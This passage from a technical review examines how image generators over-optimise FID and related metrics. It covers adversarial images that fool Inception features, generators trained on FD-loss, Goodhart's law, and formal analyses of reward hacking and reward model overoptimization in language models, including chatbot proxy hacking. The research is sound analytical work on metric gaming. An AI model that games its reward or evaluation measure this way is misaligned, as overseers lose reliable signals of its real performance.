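where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. The features can't reveal more about quality than the image itself does. This is true of every encoder, though, including the one that Jia and colleagues propose, and the inequality doesn't indicate how much information an encoder loses.

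*The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier evidence that ImageNet classifiers rely more on texture than on shape. Their features can still discard texture that doesn't help with recognition. For example, a classifier can use the texture of fur to recognise a dog but respond weakly to a faint grain over the whole picture. If fur counts for more than shape, images of misshapen dogs with convincing fur may also do little to worsen FID. That would fit the two-headed dogs that appeared when Mathiasen and Hvilshøj trained BigGAN on FID.

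Inception also discards information about position. To produce its final features, it averages the 64 cells in each of 2,048 maps, which are 8 × 8 grids. If one map responds to an eye with a value of 6.4 in a single cell and 0 elsewhere, its average is 0.1 whether the eye is in the right place or on the chin. In practice, a misplaced eye will probably change some other maps, because each cell depends on a wide area of the picture. But a small local fault affects few of the 64 cells and changes the averages very little.

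Kynkäänniemi and colleagues tested which parts of an image most affect FID by computing the statistics of 49,999 generated images, adding one more, and tracing how each region of the new image affected the score. For portraits, the most influential regions were typically outside the face. ImageNet has no category for people, so the features respond to objects such as seat belts, bow ties and mortarboards. The results were more sensible for cats, which have several ImageNet categories. A portrait generator can therefore lower its FID by matching how often seat belts appear in the real images, while mistakes in the faces affect the score less.

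Metrics for video and text have similar problems. The usual Fréchet distance for video uses I3D, an encoder trained to recognise actions. Lee and Kim repeated a 2024 test by adding motion blur to 2,048 real clips. In one version the blur was the same in every frame, and in the other it changed from frame to frame, which made the clips flicker. At the harshest setting, the flickering version's distance from the original clips was only 7% greater than the other version's. For text, MAUVE with its default encoder hardly responds to gibberish at the start of a passage.

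The Fréchet distance compares only the mean and covariance of the features. Quite different distributions can share both, so a difference can be present in the features and still not affect the distance.

### How a blind spot leads to new faults

Training leaves some faults uncorrected because the metric cannot detect them. It adds new faults when the quickest way to change the features differs from how a person would fix the picture.

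Suppose an encoder has a single feature, z = a + 10b, where a is the brightness of a lamp in the picture and b is the strength of a fine speckle. Real pictures have a = 1 and b = 0, so z = 1. The generator makes the lamp too dim, with a = 0.5 and b = 0, so z = 0.5. If the loss is (z − 1)², its gradient is ten times as large for speckle as for brightness, so gradient descent adds ten units of speckle for every unit of brightness. It stops at a = 0.505 and b = 0.0495, where z = 1 and the loss is zero. The lamp is still about half as bright as it should be, and the picture now has speckle that real pictures lack.

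Fixing the lamp properly would also have reduced the loss to zero. The encoder can't distinguish between the two solutions, and gradient descent takes the one that needs less change. Adversarial examples exploit image classifiers in much the same way. But a generator has less freedom than someone editing pixels, because it can add only patterns its network can produce.

### Images made to fool the metric

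The first clear demonstrations concerned the Inception Score, which is high when Inception is confident about the category of each image and the images are spread evenly over the categories:

$$\mathrm{IS}=\exp\Bigl(\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p(y\mid x)\,\Vert\,p(y)\bigr)\Bigr)$$

Here p(y|x) is the probabilities Inception assigns to the categories for image x, and p(y) is their average over all images. If Inception is certain about every image and the images are spread evenly across 1,000 categories, the divergence is log 1,000 for each image, so the maximum score is 1,000. Barratt and Sharma (2018), in *A Note on the Inception Score*, used gradients to adjust images until they scored about 900, although the images didn't resemble their supposed categories. Real validation photographs score 232 in Yang and colleagues' evaluation. A generator could also reach the maximum with a single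 picture per category, so a high score doesn't rule out a severe lack of variety.

Chen got a similar result with FID, which should be harder to fool because it compares generated images with real ones. Chen started with 512 images of random noise, each 64 × 64 pixels, and adjusted the pixels by gradient descent until the mean and covariance of their Inception features were close to those of a set of ImageNet photographs. The images still looked like noise, but their FID was 24.7, better than the 58.6 for held-out real photographs. With CIFAR-10 photographs, the scores were 31.1 for the noise and 76.0 for the real images. KID, which Chen hadn't optimised, was practically zero for both the noise and the real ImageNet photographs.

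The comparison favours the noise. With only 512 images in each set, chance differences account for most of the FID of 58.6 between the two sets of real photographs. Chen also fitted the noise to the photographs that later served as the reference, so its advantage would probably shrink against a new set. The experiment still proves that worthless images can have an excellent FID. It doesn't show that a generator would learn to make them, because Chen changed the pixels directly, with 12,288 adjustable values per image to control only 2,048 features.

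An experiment in *AdvFD* started from good pictures instead. The researchers kept pMF-B fixed and learned one pattern to add to all of its images, solely to lower FID. The pattern covered the images with visible fine-grained artefacts, yet FID fell from 3.31 to 2.56. A single pattern can't repair a malformed dog in one picture and a missing wheel in another, so the 23% drop can hardly reflect better objects.

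This shows that a harmful shortcut exists close to the output of a working generator, but training does not necessarily lead to it. When Yang and colleagues trained the generator itself on FD computed on Inception features, FID fell much further, and they judged the pictures to be better than before.

They also stress-tested how far a generator could go in the wrong direction by training pMF-B on Inception-based scores, including the Inception Score, at 100 times the normal learning rate. The table compares the result with ordinary training on FD. Lower is better for FID and FDr6.

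| Images | Inception Score | FID | FDr6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real validation photographs | 232 | 1.68 | 1.00 |
| pMF-B before training on a metric | 255 | 3.31 | 13.70 |
| pMF-B after ordinary training on Inception's FD | 295 | 0.81 | 10.81 |
| pMF-B after the stress test | 660 | 2.09 | 50.66 |

The stress test improved the generator's FID and Inception Score, but its pictures had obvious artefacts and unnatural colours, and the average ratio over the five encoders other than Inception rose from 16.0 to 60.5. Yang and colleagues had repeatedly seen similar failures in early experiments, where images were poor despite FIDs between 0.9 and 2.1 and Inception Scores between 500 and 900.

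The stress test is stronger evidence than Chen's noise because a real generator produced the images. It is still an extreme case, because the Inception Score keeps rewarding confidence well beyond the level of real photographs and the learning rate allowed very large changes to the network. Yang and colleagues didn't test how much each contributed.

### Fréchet hacking in ordinary training

*AdvFD* reports a case that fits the definition of Fréchet hacking well and arose without anyone trying to induce it. The researchers trained JiT-B, the smallest JiT generator, to make images in one pass, with Inception's FD as the loss. Between steps 50,000 and 75,000, the Inception ratio fell by 29.4% while the CLIP ratio rose by 8.5%. Both figures come from the same run, so a different sampler or starting point can't explain why they diverged. However, the rise on CLIP is modest, and this is only one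 run.

Yang and colleagues' results show how much this depends on the generator. They trained nine generators on Inception's FD alone, for 100 epochs each:

| Generator | FID before | FID after | FDr6 before | FDr6 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pMF-B | 3.31 | 0.77 | 13.70 | 10.66 |
| pMF-L | 2.72 | 0.73 | 9.09 | 6.19 |
| pMF-H | 2.29 | 0.72 | 6.87 | 4.86 |
| iMF-B | 3.45 | 0.79 | 15.29 | 11.34 |
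| iMF-L | 1.93 | 0.75 | 9.06 | 6.63 |
| iMF-XL | 1.82 | 0.72 | 8.39 | 6.01 |
| JiT-B | 3.71 | 0.76 | 15.65 | 22.48 |
| JiT-L | 2.59 | 0.73 | 10.73 | 12.75 |
| JiT-H | 1.97 | 0.72 | 7.66 | 10.18 |

FDr6 improved for all six pixel-MeanFlow (pMF) and improved MeanFlow (iMF) generators, so training on a single old encoder can bring real benefits. But FDr6 got worse for all three JiT generators. After training, all nine generators had similar FIDs, between 0.72 and 0.79, even though their FDr6 ranged from 4.86 to 22.48.

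The JiT comparison isn't entirely fair, because the original generators used 50 steps and the trained ones used one. Without FD-loss, JiT doesn't produce sensible pictures in one step, so some of JiT-B's rise in FDr6 may come from using fewer steps.

That drawback was avoidable, though. With SigLIP2, Inception and MAE in the loss, a one-step JiT-B reached an FDr6 of 5.53. On the three encoders outside that loss, its average ratio was 8.45, compared with 15.06 for the 50-step original. The network could therefore make much better images in one step than it did when trained on Inception's FD alone.

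Training JiT-H on Inception slightly improved its ConvNeXt and CLIP ratios, but worsened its SigLIP2 ratio from 11.91 to 20.70 and its MAE ratio from 5.65 to 13.21. MAE learned by reconstructing hidden patches of images, so its features probably retain more local detail than Inception's. The sharp rise in the MAE ratio therefore suggests that much of the damage was in fine detail.

Precision and recall would not have revealed the problem. After training on Inception alone, JiT-B had a precision of 0.76 and a recall of 0.67, each within 0.01 of the value for real validation photographs. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues warned in 2022 that the usual versions of these measures also rely on ImageNet classifiers, so they can miss the same flaws as FID.

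JiT may be more vulnerable because it had to learn one-step generation from the loss itself, whereas the pMF and iMF generators already worked in one step and needed only refinement. Yang and colleagues also used a learning rate ten times as high for JiT. Both differences allow a narrow loss to change the generator more, but no experiment has separated their effects.

Newer encoders have the same weakness. When Yang and colleagues trained JiT-L on SigLIP2 alone, the SigLIP2 ratio fell from 19.37 to 2.20, but MAE's rose from 8.07 to 27.68 and Inception's roughly doubled. Adding MAE to the loss brought the MAE ratio down to 0.96 and left SigLIP2's almost unchanged, at 2.23. The generator could therefore achieve low ratios on both encoders, but training on SigLIP2 alone did not produce that result.

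Over-optimisation can also be milder, with FID improving while image quality stays the same. After training on Inception, pMF-B had an FID of 0.81, but Yang and colleagues didn't think its images looked better than those of some generators with FIDs between 1.0 and 1.5. Lowering FID further would not necessarily have fixed the remaining faults.

Long training can also fail for reasons other than hacking. In *AdvFD*, extending JiT-B's training on three encoders raised FID from 1.00 to 1.71 and FDr6 from 5.53 to 7.70. The average over the held-out encoders hardly changed, from 8.45 to 8.63. This implies that the average over the encoders in the loss rose from 2.61 to 6.77, so the generator mainly got worse at its training objective. Hacking would have lowered that average, so unstable optimisation seems a likelier cause.

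### Choosing images and copying them

A generator's FID can improve without any change to the generator. In 2022, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues generated 250,000 portraits with StyleGAN2 and gave each one a weight. They adjusted the weights by gradient descent to minimise FID, then sampled 50,000 of the portraits according to those weights. FID fell from 5.30 to 1.78.

The researchers saw no clear difference in the pictures, although an improvement of 66.4% would normally be obvious. The portraits with the largest and smallest weights included realistic and flawed faces in roughly equal proportions. The researchers then measured the same selection with other encoders. The Fréchet distance fell by 37.0% with ResNet-50, another ImageNet classifier, but by only 12.7% with SwAV, which learned without labels, and 4.3% with CLIP. In another comparison, where the pictures did improve, the CLIP distance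 fell by about 40%, so the small drop here isn't simply due to CLIP being insensitive.

Part of the gain came from matching the frequencies of ImageNet categories. In a simpler selection, the researchers found the most likely category for each image, such as "seat belt" or "bow tie" for a portrait, and chose generated images so that each category appeared as often as in the real data. This alone lowered FID by about 10% on each of five datasets.

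FID gives incidental details, such as the proportion of bow ties, far more weight than most users would want. Getting that proportion right is, strictly speaking, part of matching the real distribution. But a method that happens to reproduce such details better can win a comparison without making better faces.

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found a likely example in Projected FastGAN, whose discriminator uses features from an ImageNet classifier. They compared its portraits with those from a StyleGAN2 model with similar FID and recall. Projected FastGAN's faces were more distorted, and its distance from real portraits was significantly larger when measured with CLIP. An earlier human preference study by Projected FastGAN's developers had also found its portraits worse than StyleGAN2's. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues think the discriminator accidentally passed on information about ImageNet categories,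 which the generator then learned to reproduce. FD-loss with Inception makes this connection explicit by putting the evaluation encoder itself into the loss.

Later work found a smaller role for ImageNet categories in at least one case. Lee and Kim took the FID between COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and images generated by Stable Diffusion 1.5, and split it into additive contributions from separate directions in feature space. The largest contribution, 24.0% of the distance, came from a direction related to how simple or cluttered the scene was. A direction associated with food categories such as Dungeness crab and mashed potato ranked third but contributed only 2.5%. Portraits may be an especially bad case because ImageNet has no category for their main subject.

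Copying real images is an even simpler way to get a good score. Because the training set is the usual reference for FID, an exact copy of it would score zero, better than any new photographs. Ching-Yuan Bai and colleagues studied this in *On Training Sample Memorization* (2021) through a contest on Kaggle, a data-science competition website, that drew more than 11,000 models. The organisers expected copying, so they ranked models by combining FID with a penalty for images too close to the training data. They then read the code of the 1,000 best models. Some entrants had memorised images deliberately, but the organisers also found that unintentional memorisation was common in popular types of generator.

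FD-loss makes direct copying harder because the generator never receives the real photographs. With Inception, it receives only the mean and covariance, about two million numbers that summarise more than a million images. However, a generator that memorised photographs in its original training can still reproduce them, and the Fréchet distance would not penalise it.

### Choosing sampler settings by FID

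Developers also use FID to choose the settings a finished model uses to generate images. Lee and Kim describe two such settings in Stable Diffusion 1.5: guidance strength, which controls how closely pictures follow the prompt, and the number of sampling steps. Increasing either one raises the average ImageReward score but worsens FID on COCO. A developer who tuned either setting for the lowest FID would therefore get pictures with lower individual ImageReward scores on average.

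The model's pictures are simpler than COCO photographs and more often show a single object. Raising the number of steps from 15 to 50 makes them simpler still, and this one direction of difference accounts for about two thirds of the rise in FID. The same kind of difference also dominates the distance when DINOv2 replaces Inception, so a newer encoder would not remove it.

FID is working as intended here, because the pictures really do move further from COCO, but that distance doesn't measure picture quality. A sampler with fewer steps is less accurate, but its errors keep the pictures closer to COCO's cluttered scenes. ImageReward isn't a reliable measure of quality either, since training on it led Li and colleagues' generator to make similar-looking pictures with rainbow patterns. But the extra steps also reduce the sampler's numerical error, which is an independent reason to think they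 improve individual pictures. Lee and Kim found that more steps lower FID with some other reference collections, so the number of steps that gives the best FID depends on which reference photographs the developer chose.

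## Is this Goodhart's law, and does theory predict when it strikes?

In all these cases, a score that usually correlates with picture quality stopped doing so once someone optimised it. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a Goodhart effect and distinguish four ways it can happen. Some only waste effort, while others make the pictures worse.

### Four forms

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. Picking the item with the best measured value selects partly for merit and partly for lucky errors. Choosing the StyleGAN snapshot with the lowest FID is an example.

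Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation moves into a region where the usual relationship between the metric and the goal no longer holds. The stress test that pushed pMF-B's Inception Score far above that of real photographs fits this description. Inception was trained on photographs, so its training did little to determine how it responds to such unnatural pictures.

Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes the measure in a way that doesn't affect the goal. Generators with low FIDs tend to make good pictures because better training improves both. When Kynkäänniemi and colleagues reweighted portraits that had already been generated, FID fell sharply without any training, so the usual reason to expect better pictures was absent.

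Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with its own goals, such as the Kaggle entrants who memorised images to win a contest. An image generator trained by gradient descent has no such goals. When an optimiser produces adversarial examples that nobody intended, they are closer to extremal Goodhart, despite their name.

Manheim and Garrabrant note that the forms of Goodhart's law often occur together. Their scheme helps explain a failure afterwards, but it doesn't predict how much optimisation is too much.

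### Noise and rare large errors

The regressional form is the easiest to calculate. Let X be an item's true quality and Z an independent measurement error, both normally distributed. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the expected quality of an item whose measured value is m:

$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid X+Z=m]=\mathbb{E}[X]+\bigl(m-\mathbb{E}[X]-\mathbb{E}[Z]\bigr)\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

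If quality and error vary equally, the fraction is one half, so half of the winner's apparent lead is noise. Suppose the true FIDs of 64 checkpoints have a standard deviation of 0.1, and measurement error has the same standard deviation. The winner will appear about 0.33 better than the average checkpoint but will actually be about 0.17 better. Without measurement error, the winner would have been 0.23 better than average.

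*Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest form to beat, because Bayes' rule gives the right discount. Measuring the winner again on new images also removes the luck of a particular sample, but not a lasting bias in FID, such as the weight FID gives to bow ties.

With normal errors, the item with the better score is still more likely to be the better item, however extreme the score. Rare large errors can reverse this. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) also models the measure as the goal plus an error. If large errors are sufficiently more common than large values of the goal, the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the top-scoring items.

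A simpler error has a similar effect, in which mild selection improves quality but stronger selection undoes the gain. Suppose that picture quality follows a standard normal distribution, and that each picture's score equals its quality, except that one picture in 1,000, regardless of quality, gets a bonus of 10 points. Pictures that score above 0 have an average quality of 0.80. Raising the threshold to 2 raises the average to 2.27, but the average falls to 1.89 at a threshold of 3 and to 0.06 at a threshold of 8, because almost every picture that scores above 8 has the bonus.

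Chen's noise images show that image encoders make large errors. But it is unknown how often a generator encounters such errors during training, or at what threshold they would dominate. The errors also depend on what is in the picture, which violates the independence assumption in these models. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) formalises the law without that assumption.

### Attributes that the measure omits

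A measure can also fail without any noise if it leaves out something people value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, describe a world with several valued attributes, only some of which count towards an agent's objective. More of any attribute is always better, but a shared constraint limits them all. If an omitted attribute is above its minimum, the agent can reduce it and use the freed resources to increase an attribute that counts. So if optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum.

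Their example is a system that recommends online content. People value its advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and effect on community well-being, and total value is the sum of the four. None of the four can fall below 0, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose the system starts at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total value of 16, and its objective includes only revenue and engagement. On its way to the optimum, it can pass through 5, 5, 5 and 5, where total value is 20. It ends at 7.07, 7.07, 0 and 0, where total value is 14.1, less than at the start.

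Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large, whichever attributes the objective includes, if two conditions hold. The omitted attributes must be able to fall far enough, and changing the world too much in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable.

An encoder might respond to objects but ignore fine texture. The shared resource would then be the generator's capacity, meaning how much its network can represent. If drawing better objects used capacity needed for texture, training would make texture worse. A generator with spare capacity can improve its objects without losing texture, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. The Fréchet distance is also lowest when generated features match real ones, whereas the theorem's objective always increases with more of each attribute. A large enough generator could match the features perfectly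 and still have capacity left.

When Yang and colleagues trained JiT-L on SigLIP2 alone, its MAE ratio got much worse. Adding MAE to the loss repaired this and barely worsened the SigLIP2 ratio, so a shortage of capacity can't explain the damage.

A more likely explanation is that the quickest way to lower the SigLIP2 loss happened to cause changes that MAE detects and SigLIP2 doesn't. Omitted attributes can therefore get worse even when they don't compete for resources, but in that case the theorem doesn't predict whether they will, or by how much.

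### Defining a hackable proxy

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, proposed the first formal definition. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and J₁(π) and J₂(π) are the average total rewards that policy π earns under two reward functions. The two functions form a hackable pair if there are policies π and π′ such that

$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi')$$

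In other words, switching from one policy to the other improves the proxy and worsens the true reward.

Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner, but its proxy gives points only for the attic and bedroom. If the robot must either always clean a room or never clean it, the proxy and true reward are unhackable, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. They become hackable if the robot can choose at random. A robot that cleans only the attic, with a 10% chance each day, averages 0.1 on both measures. A robot that cleans only the kitchen, every day, averages 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward. The first robot therefore scores higher on the proxy, despite its lower true reward.

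Skalse and colleagues prove that when every random policy is allowed, a pair of reward functions is unhackable only if both rank all policies identically or one is constant. The proof relies on average reward being linear in how often a policy takes each action, so each reward function increases in a fixed direction in the space of policies. Unless the two directions coincide, some small change in policy will increase one reward and decrease the other.

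The same reasoning covers rewards for single images, because a generator's average reward is linear in how often it makes each image. The Fréchet distance isn't linear, but it can form a hackable pair with the energy distance. When a normal distribution approximates coin tosses, the two distances are smallest at different standard deviations, so changing the standard deviation from one optimum to the other improves one distance and worsens the other.

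Almost every useful proxy is hackable by this definition, so knowing that a particular proxy is hackable is little help in judging how risky it is. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is conservative.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start instead from a base policy, meaning the system's behaviour before optimisation. They define a proxy as a reward that has a positive correlation r with the true reward across the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. The proxy is hackable if a policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the base policy. In their traffic simulation, average speed was a reasonable proxy for short journey times under ordinary driving. A policy trained to maximise average speed made self-driving cars block the motorway entrances, which sped up traffic on the motorway but left cars on the ramps waiting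 indefinitely.

This is closer to what developers want to know, but the answer depends on which model is used as the base. Training the one-pass version of JiT-L on Inception alone greatly improved its FDr6, but left it worse than the original 200-pass generator's. If FDr6 is the true goal, this training counts as hacking when the base is the 200-pass generator, but not when it is the one-pass version before this training.

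The definition also leads to a guarantee. Let Δ_true and Δ_proxy be the improvements over the base policy, in units of each reward's standard deviation under that policy. Then

$$\Delta_{\text{true}}\;\ge\;\frac1r\left(\Delta_{\text{proxy}}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

where χ² (the chi-squared divergence) measures how far the new behaviour is from the old. It grows quickly when the system does things that it used to do only rarely. With r = 0.8, a proxy gain of 2 and a χ² of 6.25, the true reward must improve by at least 0.625. With a proxy gain of 3 and a χ² of 36, the bound is −0.75, so the true reward may have fallen.

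Laidlaw and colleagues also tested a chatbot, using a larger reward model as the true reward. Training on the proxy alone lowered the true reward from 16.37 to 9.16, while adding a penalty based on χ² raised it to 16.94. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the same definition and proves that its corrected proxy is not hackable.

The guarantee helps little in the most concerning image cases. The original pMF-B would almost never have made pictures with the damaging pattern that lowered its FID in *AdvFD*, so χ² would be very large and the bound would guarantee nothing. FD-loss has no term that keeps the new generator close to the old one.

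### Over-optimisation curves

Gao and colleagues measured how quickly true performance rises and falls as a language model is optimised. Because human labels are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the gold model's preferences.

They then optimised a language model against each proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. The gold score R, which starts at zero, followed these curves:

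$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

Each method has its own constants α and β, fitted to the data. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1).

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the language model could gain more from them before its gold score fell. The researchers attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, because purely regressional errors of the kind in their formula can't cause a fall. They warn that the curves may not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate the proxy.

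*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar curve for methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. Gao and colleagues' earlier formula for reinforcement learning fitted these models' win rates, as judged by GPT-4, with half the error of a quadratic curve.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of preference data. If M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the permitted KL divergence, the achievable gain grows roughly as

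$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}$$

A small K limits the gain by restricting how far the model may move. Beyond about K = log M, the data can't support any further gain. Extra data helps little because of the logarithm. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by only 40%.

They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of up to 4 billion parameters. The formula explained 94.7% to 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward. For the smallest proxy, plain log M fitted about as well, so the square root is less certain than the slow growth.

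Their theory explains why gains level off but not why they reverse. The proxy in their proof is the best possible estimate of the true reward given the data, so optimising it harder never lowers the expected true reward. Real proxies are worse estimates. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) uses a related model and is more pessimistic. In Aouad and colleagues' summary, an agent that optimises over a large space of outcomes performs catastrophically with high probability.

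The true reward may not follow a smooth curve either. Skalse and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which the true reward rose along with the proxy and then suddenly collapsed. A curve fitted to data from before such a collapse would not predict it.

These results don't carry over easily to the Fréchet distance, because adding reference photographs doesn't restore anything that the encoder discards. It only makes the estimates of the real mean and covariance more accurate, whereas adding comparisons gives a reward model new information about what people like.

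### Distribution-level and per-sample targets

A distribution-level target is safer than a fixed per-image reward in one important respect. A generator can maximise a per-image reward by making only the highest-scoring image. If a dog scores 0.9 and a cat 0.8, the best policy is to make only dogs. A penalty for moving away from the original model can preserve some cats, but making only dogs would still maximise the reward itself. The Fréchet distance penalises this collapse, as long as the encoder distinguishes dogs from cats.

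This protection exists because the FIDgrad reward changes as the generator changes. At any single step, the generator can exploit the reward much like any other per-image reward. But once dogs become too common, making another dog raises the distance, whereas a fixed reward model would continue to reward it.

Unlike the Inception Score, a distance also has a natural stopping point, because the lowest possible FD is zero and the real distribution reaches it. In practice, this limit is less effective than it could be, because the loss keeps rewarding a generator for getting closer to the reference photographs even after its FD is lower than that of held-out real photographs, as happened with pMF-H.

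The protection against collapse is also limited. A set of n distinct feature vectors can vary in at most n − 1 directions, so if real Inception features vary in all 2,048, a generator needs at least 2,049 distinct outputs to match their covariance exactly. That rules out the model that makes only one spaniel, but 2,049 outputs is only about two pictures for each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. *MIND* (2026), which proposes an alternative distance, shows how to construct 4,096 feature vectors, two for each direction, with an FID of exactly zero, though actual images with those features may not exist.

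Comparing only whole sets can also hide individual faults that a per-sample score would catch. Suppose real features have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A generator could put 1% of its pictures five standard deviations from the mean, half on each side, and give the rest a standard deviation of 0.87. The mean and variance would match those of the real features, so FD would be zero, although one picture in a hundred would be grossly wrong. A characteristic kernel would detect the difference with enough samples.

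A fault that leaves the encoder's features unchanged affects neither the per-image rewards nor the distance between the sets, so neither kind of target helps with it. A distribution-level target is therefore safer against collapse, but no safer against such faults.

Nobody appears to have fitted an over-optimisation curve for a distribution-comparison metric. The closest evidence is the JiT-B run in *AdvFD*, where the Inception ratio kept falling while the CLIP ratio rose. That run doesn't establish a formula or a turning point that would apply to other generators. By contrast, when Yang and colleagues trained pMF-B on Inception alone, the broader measure, FDr6, was slightly better after 100 epochs than after 50.

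Measuring a full curve would require a different scale for the amount of optimisation, because the KL divergence is hard to compute for a one-pass image generator. The training distance itself might work as that scale. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning and best-of-n looked much more alike when they plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead of the KL divergence. Measuring the curve would also require a trustworthy measure of quality at many points during training. Yang and colleagues used human votes to compare generators only before and after FD training, so their results can't show whether quality peaked in between.

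## How can exploitation be detected and limited?

To find such a peak, researchers need a measure that training hasn't optimised. Human votes are slow to collect, so most groups rely on held-out encoders.

### Held-out encoders

FDr6 is a weak check on a generator trained with Inception, SigLIP2 and MAE, because three of the six ratios it averages are then training targets. If all six ratios start at 6 and training lowers only those three, to 1, FDr6 falls from 6 to 3.5. This looks like a 42% improvement, even though the ratios for the three encoders not used in training haven't changed.

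The effect can be large enough to reverse a ranking. In *AdvFD*'s comparison, JiT-L has an FDr6 of 3.24 after three-encoder training, better than the 3.57 of BAR-L, which had no FD training. But BAR-L does better on the held-out ratio, *AdvFD*'s separate average over ConvNeXt, DINOv2 and CLIP, with 3.35 to JiT-L's 5.46.

Some held-out encoders are more independent than others. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (Passaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) ignores any score from an encoder that is in the training reward or closely related to one that is. By that rule, CLIP might not count as held out in *AdvFD*, because SigLIP2, like CLIP, learned from images paired with text. Whether an encoder is held out can also depend on the generator. Several generators in the same comparison learned to imitate a pretrained encoder's features during their original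 training, which probably improves their scores on that encoder and similar ones.

### Human votes and copied photographs

Human judgement doesn't depend on an encoder, but small differences take many votes to detect. If two generators are equally good, the share of 100 votes that goes to one of them has a standard error of five percentage points, so a result of 55% could easily be chance. Detecting a true preference of 52% takes about 2,500 votes, and more if the same few people cast them. So votes are practical for comparing a few finished models, but not for checking every snapshot during training.

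Models that predict human preferences, such as ImageReward and PickScore, need far fewer resources. Passaro and colleagues report these models' scores but don't use them to measure over-optimisation, because the models rate each picture alone and so can't detect a lack of variety.

A copied photograph would do well with both voters and encoders. Measuring FID against unseen test images instead of the training set can fail to expose a model that only outputs copies of its training images. Jiralerspong, Bose and colleagues found in *Feature Likelihood Divergence* that such copies still scored better than the best generators of the time, because they are real photographs.

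Their own measure penalises copying. It places a Gaussian around each generated image's feature vector and adjusts the widths to make the training images as likely as possible. It then measures how likely the test images are under the same Gaussians. With a single feature, the width that makes a training image at distance δ most likely is δ. A near-copy at distance 0.01 therefore gets a Gaussian of width 0.01, which gives almost no probability to a test image one unit away. If the Gaussians make the training images more likely than the test images, the model is overfitting.

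### A test that shows the direction of the error

FID also doesn't show how large a value chance alone would produce. Chen addresses this with ZID, which is based on a permutation test. The software pools the real and generated features and computes a score for the difference between the two sets. It then shuffles the "real" and "generated" labels and recomputes the score, typically 499 times. If both sets came from the same distribution, the true labels would be as arbitrary as the shuffled ones. The p-value is the share of labellings, including the true one, that score at least as high as the true one.

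For example, suppose the real values are 1, 2 and 3 and the generated values are 7, 8 and 9, so the means differ by 6. There are 20 ways to divide these six numbers into two labelled groups of three, and only two give a difference that large. The p-value from checking every division is therefore 0.1.

ZID's score compares two totals, the similarity among real images and the similarity among generated ones, with the values expected if the images were labelled real or generated at random. If the generated images differ from the real ones in their average features, both totals are higher than those values. If the generated images are too alike, the totals tend to move in opposite directions, so their difference shows which set is more spread out. Chen computes the totals with three definitions of similarity, including a narrow-bandwidth Gaussian kernel that responds to near-duplicates. A strong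 signal from any one definition can raise the score, but ZID reports which set is more spread out only when the definitions with a clear signal agree.

The direction is useful because opposite faults can have almost the same FID. For one ImageNet class, the generator DiT-XL/2 had an FID of 121.0 at the weakest guidance setting and 121.3 at the strongest. ZID's signed reading was +44.7 at the weakest setting, meaning too much spread, and −128.3 at the strongest, meaning too little. Precision and recall are consistent with this, since precision was higher at the strongest setting (0.77 versus 0.41) and recall was lower (0.11 versus 0.73).

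Chen also altered real image features in eight ways and compared ZID with 12 other measures, using 200 samples per set. ZID detected each kind of alteration at least 70% of the time. Every other measure detected at least one kind 8% of the time or less, although some beat ZID on the kind they detected best.

A low p-value shows that two sets differ, but not that the difference matters. ZID gave the lowest possible p-value, 0.002, to every setting of BigGAN and DiT-XL/2 that Chen compared with real images, so p-values can't rank these generators.

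The p-value is also valid only if the generated images are independent of the reference photographs. Chen's optimised noise images scored 17.2, compared with 0.86 for real photographs, and no shuffled labelling scored as high. But the noise images had been optimised using the same reference photographs, so Chen treats the p-value as descriptive only. FD-loss similarly trains a generator on statistics of the training set, so a valid test of such a generator needs photographs from outside that set.

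### Comparing sorted projections

*MIND* proposes a distance that a matching mean and covariance can't bring to zero. It projects the features onto random directions, as SOL does for text, then sorts the projected values from each set and compares them in order:

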